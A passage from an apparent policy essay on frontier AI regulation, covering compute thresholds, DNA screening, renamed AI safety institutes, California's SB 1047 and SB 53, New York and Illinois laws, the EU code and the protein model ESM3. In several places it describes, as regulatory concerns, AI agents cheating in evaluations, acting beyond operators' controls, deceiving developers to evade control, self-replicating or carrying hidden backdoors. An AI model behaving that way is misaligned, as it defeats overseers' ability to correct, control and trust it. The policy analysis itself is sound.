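Ball also doubts that a government could enforce rules on models. Software keeps improving, so later developers can get the same performance with much less computation. In late 2023 the French startup Mistral released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from the previous year, at about a quarter of the size. If a new design cut the necessary computation by 10%, regulators would have to decide whether to lower the threshold by 10%, even though the saving might apply only to some models. Large companies will mostly comply with requirements to report to the Commerce Department, but terrorists won't. To keep dangerous models away from them, the government would have to remove open models, scientific datasets and common programming tools from the internet, which Ball thinks would take something like China's Great Firewall.

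One of his examples also counts against the biological threshold. CodonBERT, a model that designs mRNA sequences, needed only four ordinary Nvidia chips, or about $1,000 of rented computing. By a rough calculation, that buys less than a hundredth of the 10^23 operations that would have triggered a report. CodonBERT isn't a weapon, but a small group could train a more dangerous model on the same budget and stay far below the threshold.

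Ball would rather regulate physical things. He suggests export controls on DNA synthesis machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks on customers of data centres and of cloud labs, where scientists run automated experiments remotely. He cites Biden's executive order approvingly on screening.

The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The framework was to cover which sequences should raise concern, how to check customers, and how to report suspicious activity. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report on the results every year.

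This is weaker than the compulsory screening Ball had in mind. Terrorists don't apply for federal grants, so the rule relied on suppliers wanting to sell to scientists who do, and then checking all their customers because one system was simpler. Suppliers that didn't need those scientists' business could carry on as before. Still, the screening provisions are good evidence of sincere concern about pathogens. So is the study of how AI could worsen or reduce biological risks, which the order commissioned from the National Academies, a body of scientists that advises the government.

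Ball's enforcement argument is stronger against licensing or a ban than against Biden's executive order. A reporting requirement for the largest training runs needs only a few big companies to comply, and Ball expects them to. He also doubted that a chatbot could add much to what is already on the internet. The laboratory trial in Cambridge has so far supported that doubt for beginners doing lab work, but the 2025 virology results make it harder to maintain for written advice.

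His objection does create a problem for advocates who talk only about bioweapons. If DNA suppliers are a better place to stop an attack, these advocates have to explain why general-purpose models need rules. The order's drafters could point to the other dangers they had named. An advocate who had mentioned only pathogens couldn't do that, and a sceptical official might well conclude that pathogens weren't the real concern.

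### The cost to ordinary biosecurity

Even sincere warnings about AI can draw attention away from older problems. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that people, including non-experts, can already cause biological harm without AI. Its researchers write that focusing only on AI "may detract from existing, foundational biosecurity gaps".

One of these gaps is in the rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. According to CSET, the rules don't adequately define which experiments are risky enough to need oversight, so people find them hard to interpret and apply. A clearer standard would also help with AI, because a pathogen designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and the same rules could cover that laboratory work whether or not the idea came from an AI model.

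CSET warns of this displacement without showing that it happened. In one respect the order did the opposite, since concern about AI led to presidential backing for DNA screening, and CSET itself cites the rule for federally funded research as a useful barrier. But Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His replacement order, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes the policies it was removing as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither phrase is an argument against checking who buys DNA, but the screening instructions lost their presidential backing because they happened to be in an AI order.

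That is a drawback of using AI policy to promote biosecurity, and it falls on people who care mainly about pathogens. No one can know whether a separate biosecurity order in 2023 would have fared better, but Trump would have had less reason to cancel it.

### What computation measures

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes a more general criticism of the threshold of 10^26 operations. It argues that American policy has come to treat the computation behind a model as a measure of how dangerous it is, and traces this to research showing that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and computation. Officials found computation attractive because they could count it. Chips pass through ports and sit in data centres, and governments already knew how to license their export, whereas intent and actual use are much harder to observe. The government therefore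 regulated computation without first defining the "weaponization" it meant to prevent.

Ball had made a related point when he called compute thresholds an early attempt to make AI "legible" to the state. He borrowed the idea from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it to describe how governments simplify the world so that they can act on it. The threat of bioweapons made the danger of AI legible to officials, and counting computing operations did the same for the models. Gupta and Reddie object that the number of operations doesn't match the danger.

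One argument against thresholds for frontier models is that they would miss small military systems while drawing scrutiny to very large models with harmless uses. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A dataset of Chinese origin can train a small system to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No such threshold would cover either example.

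Gupta and Reddie also think rules of this kind are politically fragile. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that extended export controls from chips to the weights of advanced models. Within four months the new administration said it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it authorised sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie observe that the administration did not have to show that the harm had gone away, because nobody had specified what the harm was.

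They would define weaponization by deliberate use or demonstrated capability to cause harm, test for it continuously, and adjust the thresholds based on the results. A chemical test, for example, would measure whether a system could design something new and dangerous, because reciting facts about a known agent proves little. They want an independent public body to run the tests, and they propose the American institute. They don't claim that computation is irrelevant.

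This is a strong case against relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations to catch weapons risks, but their account of Biden's order is incomplete. They explain its thresholds as a response to CBRN and cyber risks, and leave out both the evasion of human control and the lower threshold for biological data. The lower threshold matters because the drafters had evidently noticed that a smaller model with the right data could be dangerous, even if they still set that threshold in operations.

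The other omission matters more for the wedge charge. The size of a general training run is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. It is a somewhat better, though still crude, sign that a model has the broad abilities that could make it hard to control. The general threshold therefore suits the fear of losing control better than the fear of bioterrorism. The order named loss of control as a danger too, so supporters who were mainly worried about it wouldn't have needed to hide that, though a critic could take the threshold as a clue to what some of them really wanted.

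### What the renamed institutes kept

Revoking the order ended the reporting duty. The government bodies that test advanced models survived under new names, and observers disagreed about what this meant. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the American change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission", as reported in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. If the advocacy group is right, risks that are easy to understand, such as bioweapons, may have kept the institutes going until they could study harder ones, whereas Carvao's view suggests that governments may have kept only the part of the work they understood.

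Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its brief was to explore all the risks, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

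The press release doesn't mention AI systems escaping control, but Kyle raised the subject ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He said nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, the country must not ignore them, and the institute would be critical to the work. As with Amodei's testimony, the longer document covered loss of control, while the publicity was mostly about misuse.

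Britain therefore dropped social harms from its institute's work but kept loss of control, at least by its minister's account. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the new partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that using frontier models in national security creates its own dangers, including vulnerability to cyberattack.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, still within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is a cabinet member's version of the wedge charge, though he didn't single out biology. Yet in the same statement he told the center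 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would be odd for him to keep the government testing models for biological danger if he thought the danger was invented.

Lutnick's list omits evasion of human control and self-replication, which Biden's order had named. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that an evaluator can already show, and in 2025 that meant biological risks much more than misalignment. The center was to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in systems from foreign adversaries. Such tests might produce methods that are useful for finding hidden aims in American models too, but the statement does not direct the center to look for them there.

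Biology wasn't always prominent afterwards. NIST's slides from March (2026) list five areas of focus for CAISI: the spread of AI through the American economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. But CAISI continued testing models. In May, Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

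NIST also revived the institute's consortium of outside organisations and took "safety" out of its name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of the consortium's six working groups covers chemical and biological security. Another covers bias, which is a little surprising given Trump's complaints about ideology.

The first benchmark from the center's partnership with Scale AI also covered a legible risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

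### From bioweapons to cyberattacks and runaway agents

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back a little of the oversight he had cancelled. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify.

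That decision depends on a model's cyber capabilities, which the government measures with classified tests. Gupta and Reddie would presumably welcome a test of ability instead of a count of operations, though they wanted more openness about how such tests work. The decision doesn't depend on biology. It doesn't depend on loss of control either, although a presidential memorandum three days later required AI systems in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

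The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety (for example, building human values into AI) to security (for example, protecting systems from outside attack). It also points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers don't take part. However, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by the autumn CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its remit in late 2026, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". The named risks are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The remit doesn't mention loss of control, though many people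 who fear it use the word superintelligence for the systems they fear.

The center's work had nonetheless begun to move in that direction. Its page features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that take significant actions without being told to, in breach of their operators' controls. Advocates had been describing this problem as misalignment and loss of control.

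The guidance is the best American evidence that an institution which survived by working on easily understood risks could later turn to others. It is less clear that the focus on biology made this possible. The center lists cybersecurity first among the risks, and cyber capability prompted Trump to act in June. The two agencies that joined CAISSI in October, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have existed regardless of the arguments about pathogens. By then, the public was also reading reports of AI agents out of control. Events had made the danger easy to understand, which probably did more to put it on the agenda than three years of biological testing.

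The center that biology helped to preserve was also struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a body that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Commerce officials hired a director in April and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that political appointees might soften findings on anything from cyberattacks to bioweapons, though others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to make it permanent in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards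 and Innovation*.

For Britain, Kyle's statement supports the more hopeful reading, though a minister's promise is weaker evidence than a research programme. In the United States, Carvao's reading fits the first year well, and the October guidance is evidence against it but does not refute it. Samin had feared that officials who acted on bioweapons would be unwilling to address the larger danger later. American officials did address it later, but developers can ignore their advice, whereas Biden's order required companies to report what they knew about self-replication.

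## California's bills, the EU code and the attacks on their backers

Federal guidance on runaway agents is voluntary, but California has required developers to report some incidents of that kind since January 2026. The state's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Safety advocates backed both bills. The committee papers for SB 1047 are public, so anyone can check which dangers legislators were told about before they voted.

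### Weapons, crimes and escapes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to secure it, write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut it down. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

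SB 53 still uses the number of training operations to decide which models it covers, but it relies mainly on disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut models down.

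| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | attacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Autonomous conduct | acts with "limited human oversight" that would be crimes if a person did them | murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight" |
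| Escape | not a separate harm, but "escape of the model weights" could be a safety incident | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Scale | mass casualties, or for the middle two rows $500 million in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Without its weapons clause, SB 1047 would still have covered cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI systems with little supervision. SB 53 without its weapons clause would cover almost nothing but AI systems acting on their own. Its cyberattack clause applies only when the model has no meaningful supervision, so an attack in which a criminal directs every step appears to fall outside the definition.

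Other provisions make little sense as precautions against terrorists. Under SB 1047, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" was a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it didn't cover stolen copies, and a developer can stop a dangerous customer by closing the account. Under SB 53, it is an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which terrorists can't reach unless they steal one or get a job at the company.

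Critics have a better case on the findings, the opening passages in which legislators explain why the state needs a law. SB 1047's findings name "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", along with cyber weapons. Their closest reference to loss of control is a phrase about AI "not properly subject to human controls". Anyone who read only the findings would have taken it for a bill about weapons. SB 53's findings list "biological attacks, and loss of control" together. SB 53 was the more explicit bill, even though SB 1047's defeat would have given anyone with a hidden purpose more reason to hide it.

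Both bills also exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, which is roughly the first test 1a3orn had set for evidence about chatbots and bioweapons. Early drafts of SB 1047 applied this comparison to every kind of harm, so a model's capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be much harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill was supposed to cover some autonomous conduct, but the early draft might not have covered this case, because the robot's creator could just as easily have stabbed people without it. The committee narrowed the exclusion to information, where the comparison works well.

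### Which danger reached which audience

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps to write it. SB 1047's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The Action Fund is the most relevant of the three here because its parent organisation had already said publicly what it feared most.

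State senators read about both dangers, but misuse was more prominent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis from April 2024, identifies the bill's central concern as the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". It also quotes the extinction statement in full and calls the need for rules especially urgent because of existential risks. The analysis summarises a clause in the draft bill that told developers not to train a model if an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

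The Assembly's version, from June, opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and it called the amended bill a strong framework for dealing with that risk. Committee staff wrote these papers, so they don't record what the sponsors chose to stress, but they do show that legislators on both committees were told of the larger fear in writing.

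Wiener led with neither danger. In his statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he talks about medicine, wildfires and the lessons of letting earlier technologies grow unchecked. In the Senate paper, he defends the threshold of 10^26 operations by saying that tests of existing models showed "warning signs" of hazardous capabilities in much larger ones, but he doesn't specify which capabilities. Many legislators promote their bills in similarly general terms. A critic might call his argument evasive, but he doesn't appeal to bioweapons.

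The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, requested wider coverage of both misuse and autonomous systems in a letter of support that its opponents could read. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the letter asked Wiener to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and for autonomous crime, and to count property damage from CBRN weapons as well as deaths.

News coverage gave the public a narrower account. KTVU's *1st in the nation A.I. safety bill passes CA Senate* presented the bill as a safeguard against cyberattacks on infrastructure and the creation of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. CalMatters (2024) described it in nearly the same terms. Neither mentioned autonomous crime, though the definition included it. Reporters may have left it out because it takes longer to explain, just as Akin Gump lost the distinction between Amodei's two kinds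 of risk. This fits oddly with the wedge charge, since lawmakers had the full list while people who followed the bill through local news mostly heard about weapons and hackers.

The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have had a separate story for its own supporters, at least about the later bill, SB 53. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gave them the same description legislators had, listing the catastrophic risks in the law's own order, with weapons first and evasion of control last. That order reveals little about the Center's priorities, which its 2023 statement had made plain. The Center could still have emphasized different risks in private meetings with members.

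### New York and Illinois

Two more states adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in late 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened its portal for developers by late November 2026 and that the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law adds a requirement to hire independent auditors. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the rest later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical", including the part about a model evading control.

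By the time of the Illinois bill, its supporters could cite real events. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's decision to hold back a model because of its cyber abilities. These are all cases of misuse, but none is biological. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, came closer to misalignment when she joked that if you teach an AI to fish, "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how".

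Edly-Allen's more formal remarks were as general as Wiener's. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, she spoke of acting before a "preventable catastrophe" without naming one. WTOP's own summary of the law again named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so the press was still shortening the list in the same way two years after SB 1047.

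Hochul went further than either Illinois sponsor. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that when she announced New York's registration rules in September 2026, she was considering an amendment to require kill switches for advanced models that act out of control. Samin had expected officials to resist such changes, but Hochul was discussing one before her law had taken effect, though that doesn't mean it will pass.

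### Europe's list and a model of proteins

The European Union's drafters, by contrast, hardly needed to choose an argument. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio, who had raised the same fear with the US Senate, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. The Act also mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

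Officials in Brussels published such language in guidance for the industry's largest companies, though some advocates in Washington had assumed that officials would find it too strange. The comparison with a congressional office isn't exact, because the Brussels officials were writing technical rules under an existing law and didn't have to win a vote. But the European code states its concern about runaway systems openly rather than hiding it behind one about weapons.

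The argument in Europe has instead been about whether the rules cover biology well enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that can design proteins that don't exist in nature. The company EvolutionaryScale trained it on the sequences, shapes and functions of known proteins. A user supplies part of that information for a protein, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but EvolutionaryScale keeps the two larger ones on its own servers behind safety filters.

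Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small gains can compound because an attacker has to succeed at every step. If four independent steps were each 20% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about twice as likely to succeed. But Qureshi and colleagues based their judgements on ESM3's documentation and didn't test them. In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues doubted that such tools currently add much to the real risk.

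The legal difficulty comes earlier, because the Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply only to "general-purpose" models, which must show "significant generality" and do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't settle whether many tasks within one science are enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasoned that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more broadly than any other kind of output does. ESM3 takes in and produces proteins, and the guidelines also exclude models built for chess, weather or physical systems, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 for now.

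The gap may be wider than they think, because their computing figure for the smallest version looks like a mistake. They write that it used about 10^24 operations, ten times the Commission's threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion units they cite would use less than 10^22. Their number fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The smallest version, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails the computing threshold as well as the language requirement, and dropping the language requirement wouldn't be enough to cover it.

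The Commission could still bring ESM3 under the Act by another route. Qureshi and colleagues point out that it can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training used relatively little computation, and that the Act's criteria for this expressly mention biological sequences. The Commission would first have to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly. They would like it to take both steps and revise its guidelines to match. They also discuss amending the Act, which would be slower, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

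### What a gap says about purpose

This could be read as evidence for the wedge charge. People who mainly feared pathogens would hardly leave out a tool for designing proteins, so perhaps the talk of bioweapons was only meant to justify rules for chatbots. In Europe the inference is weak, because the Act names biological sequences and the narrower reading came later, in guidelines that don't bind the courts. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. General-purpose models have so many uses that regulators who target the models themselves have to rely on measurable properties such as size and computation, which have the drawbacks Gupta and Reddie described. Wang and colleagues have no reason to make excuses for safety advocates, since one of them, Venkatasubramanian, had called the focus on cataclysm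 speculative science fiction.

The gap in California's bills is more awkward. Even the largest ESM3 used only about a hundredth of the computation needed for SB 53 to cover a model. Biden's order would have covered it under a lower threshold for biological data. SB 1047 didn't copy that threshold, although its findings named biological weapons. The bill's text fits the suspicion that its backers cared mostly about general-purpose systems, but it fits equally well if the drafters believed the MIT exercise and thought that the biological danger came from chatbots advising amateurs, or if they didn't want a fight with every university laboratory in the state.

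The people complaining about the gap are better evidence. Qureshi and colleagues presented their paper at a technical conference on AI safety, and several of them work for groups that write AI standards and study AI governance. Moulange had co-written a report on the same problem in 2025. People who used biology only as a pretext would gain nothing from complaining about the gap, as with the biological threshold in Biden's order.

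### From hypothetical risks to "fear-mongering"

Attacks on the laws' backers mix two complaints. One is that regulation would help large AI companies by burdening their competitors. That may be right, but a company can profit from a warning that is both sincere and true. The other complaint is about honesty, and it has taken several forms that are hard to reconcile.

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 mostly didn't question its backers' honesty. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce disputed the remedy, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers couldn't rule out dangers in a model before they had trained it and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also said smaller models could be more dangerous than large ones, and it conceded part of the danger by referring to the "very real risks" of small malicious models. Eight members of Congress from California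 took the unusual step of urging Newsom to veto a state bill. They thought it concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers at the expense of harms people could already see, a criticism that, if correct, meant the backers were too open about their unusual fears.

Newsom didn't accuse anyone of bad faith in his veto message either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public a false sense of security. Gupta and Reddie later made much the same criticism of compute thresholds. Newsom accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

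The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to the subject of Politico's 2023 investigation, the Horizon Institute and its fellows. The article says that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China because they believe AI could have apocalyptic consequences. This resembles the wedge charge, with China in place of bioweapons. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for industry-linked fellows to work on such laws.

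There is little evidence about whether Horizon fellows influence legislation. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill in 2025 on access to advanced chips, but his office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped it. Horizon gave much the same defence as it had given Politico. A source close to the institute said that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. National security hawks also support the chip limits for their own reasons, which makes the coalition a fairly ordinary one.

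The best-known attack came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering", and blamed it for the wave of state laws. The charge of regulatory capture is about commercial motives, while "fear-mongering" is about honesty and could mean that Anthropic doesn't believe its warnings or that it exaggerates them. The claim of disbelief is hard to reconcile with what Amodei signed and told the Senate in 2023, well before there was a state law to lobby for. People can reasonably argue about whether Anthropic exaggerates, given the mixed record of his forecast on biology.

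Neither meaning is the wedge charge, which is about concealment, though someone could be guilty of both faults by scaring the public with exaggerated claims about pathogens while keeping quiet about extinction. Sacks was reacting to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of increasingly powerful systems that people don't fully understand. Clark had said openly what Samin wanted advocates to say, so Sacks can't have been objecting to silence. His attack suggests that candour about loss of control can also hurt advocates politically, at least with an administration that wants fewer rules, and that they can't escape accusations of bad faith just by choosing the right danger to talk about.

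Supporters of regulation also question their opponents' motives. At the Illinois signing, according to WTOP News, Pritzker said many in Washington were unwilling to act because they were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry.

### Did the advocates lose standing?

The votes suggest that these attacks did not badly damage the advocates' credibility with legislators. SB 1047 passed the California Senate 32–1 and the Assembly 48–15, CalMatters reported, after a year in which Politico's investigation and the criticism of the biological papers were public. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 seven months after Sacks's accusation, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Illinois legislators, including Republicans, passed the bill even though Trump had signed an order in December 2025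 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The backers also kept their access to policymakers, as far as outsiders can tell. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Republicans would have been the most likely to drop the fellowship if Politico's report had made it a political liability. Anthropic had representatives at the Illinois signing. In September 2026, it and other companies signed the White House accord, less than a year after a White House adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

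These facts are weaker evidence of trust than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI companies, both supported the Illinois bill, so the unanimous vote for it is little evidence of what legislators think of safety groups. Legislators may also have been reacting to the incidents Didech described. Polls don't establish trust either, because a voter can support rules for AI without having heard of the Center for AI Safety or having any opinion of its honesty. Some supporters of the chip limits that the Examiner discusses would have wanted them anyway.

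The laws that passed are also much milder than the one that failed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. California dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York and Illinois based their laws on SB 53. Illinois did add yearly audits, over the objections of the trade group TechNet, which said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators were evidently willing to make companies describe their precautions and let someone check them, but after the veto they did not give any state the power to keep a model off the market. They may have retreated because they trusted the advocates less than before, since a ban on release requires relying far more on warnings about harms that haven't happened. Newsom's objections and the companies'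 lobbying would explain the retreat just as well.

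## The dispute among advocates over saying what they believe

In October 2023, two years before Sacks accused safety advocates of frightening people too much, some of the most worried people in the movement made the opposite complaint about their colleagues. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which attacked advocates who privately thought that AI development should stop but wouldn't say so in public.

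The essay criticized support for responsible scaling policies, the if-then commitments that Anthropic had just adopted. It doesn't mention bioweapons, but a sympathetic reader soon extended its criticism to the biological argument in the comments.

### The case against moderation

Leahy and Alfour had discussed pauses with researchers, investors and politicians, and they report that too many of these people reasoned in four steps:

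1. Stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence would be great, but it isn't feasible.
2. An advocate should therefore argue for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. Anyone who states a belief that sounds too extreme, or backs a policy nobody will adopt, loses credibility on the feasible proposal.
4. An advocate should therefore be tactical about what to say, while avoiding outright lies.

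The first two steps describe ordinary politics, but Leahy and Alfour object to the conclusion. In their view, people who hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" are lying, regardless of their intent or how it feels to them. The false belief they had in mind was that most of the AI safety community thought it acceptable for companies to keep building larger models. People kept telling them this, and that they were in the minority. Leahy and Alfour believed that many in the community privately agreed with them, thinking that a saner world would already have stopped and that continuing meant a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.

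They also argued that moderates make candour harder for everyone else. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people treat as respectable, and an advocate who keeps quiet about a view because it lies outside the window helps keep it there. They said that Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, that the group that became METR had called scaling policies a "pragmatic middle ground", and that AI companies then used these statements against anyone who asked for a halt.

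This part of the argument holds even if nobody has lied. Samin had worried about how an advocate's silence affects the official being briefed, while Leahy and Alfour worried about how it affects the next advocate. If every expert who visits a senator talks about pathogens, the one who comes to talk about extinction will look like a crank, even if all the others agree with her.

Their account of motive is weaker. They wrote that people who hide their views to gain influence are "lying for personal gain". Commenters objected that someone who wants influence to prevent a catastrophe isn't seeking personal gain in the usual sense, and Alfour conceded that he could have been clearer. The essay also relies on private conversations that readers can't check. The one person it singles out for staying silent is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, and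 who had helped develop scaling policies.

### Christiano, Greenblatt and the charge of bad faith

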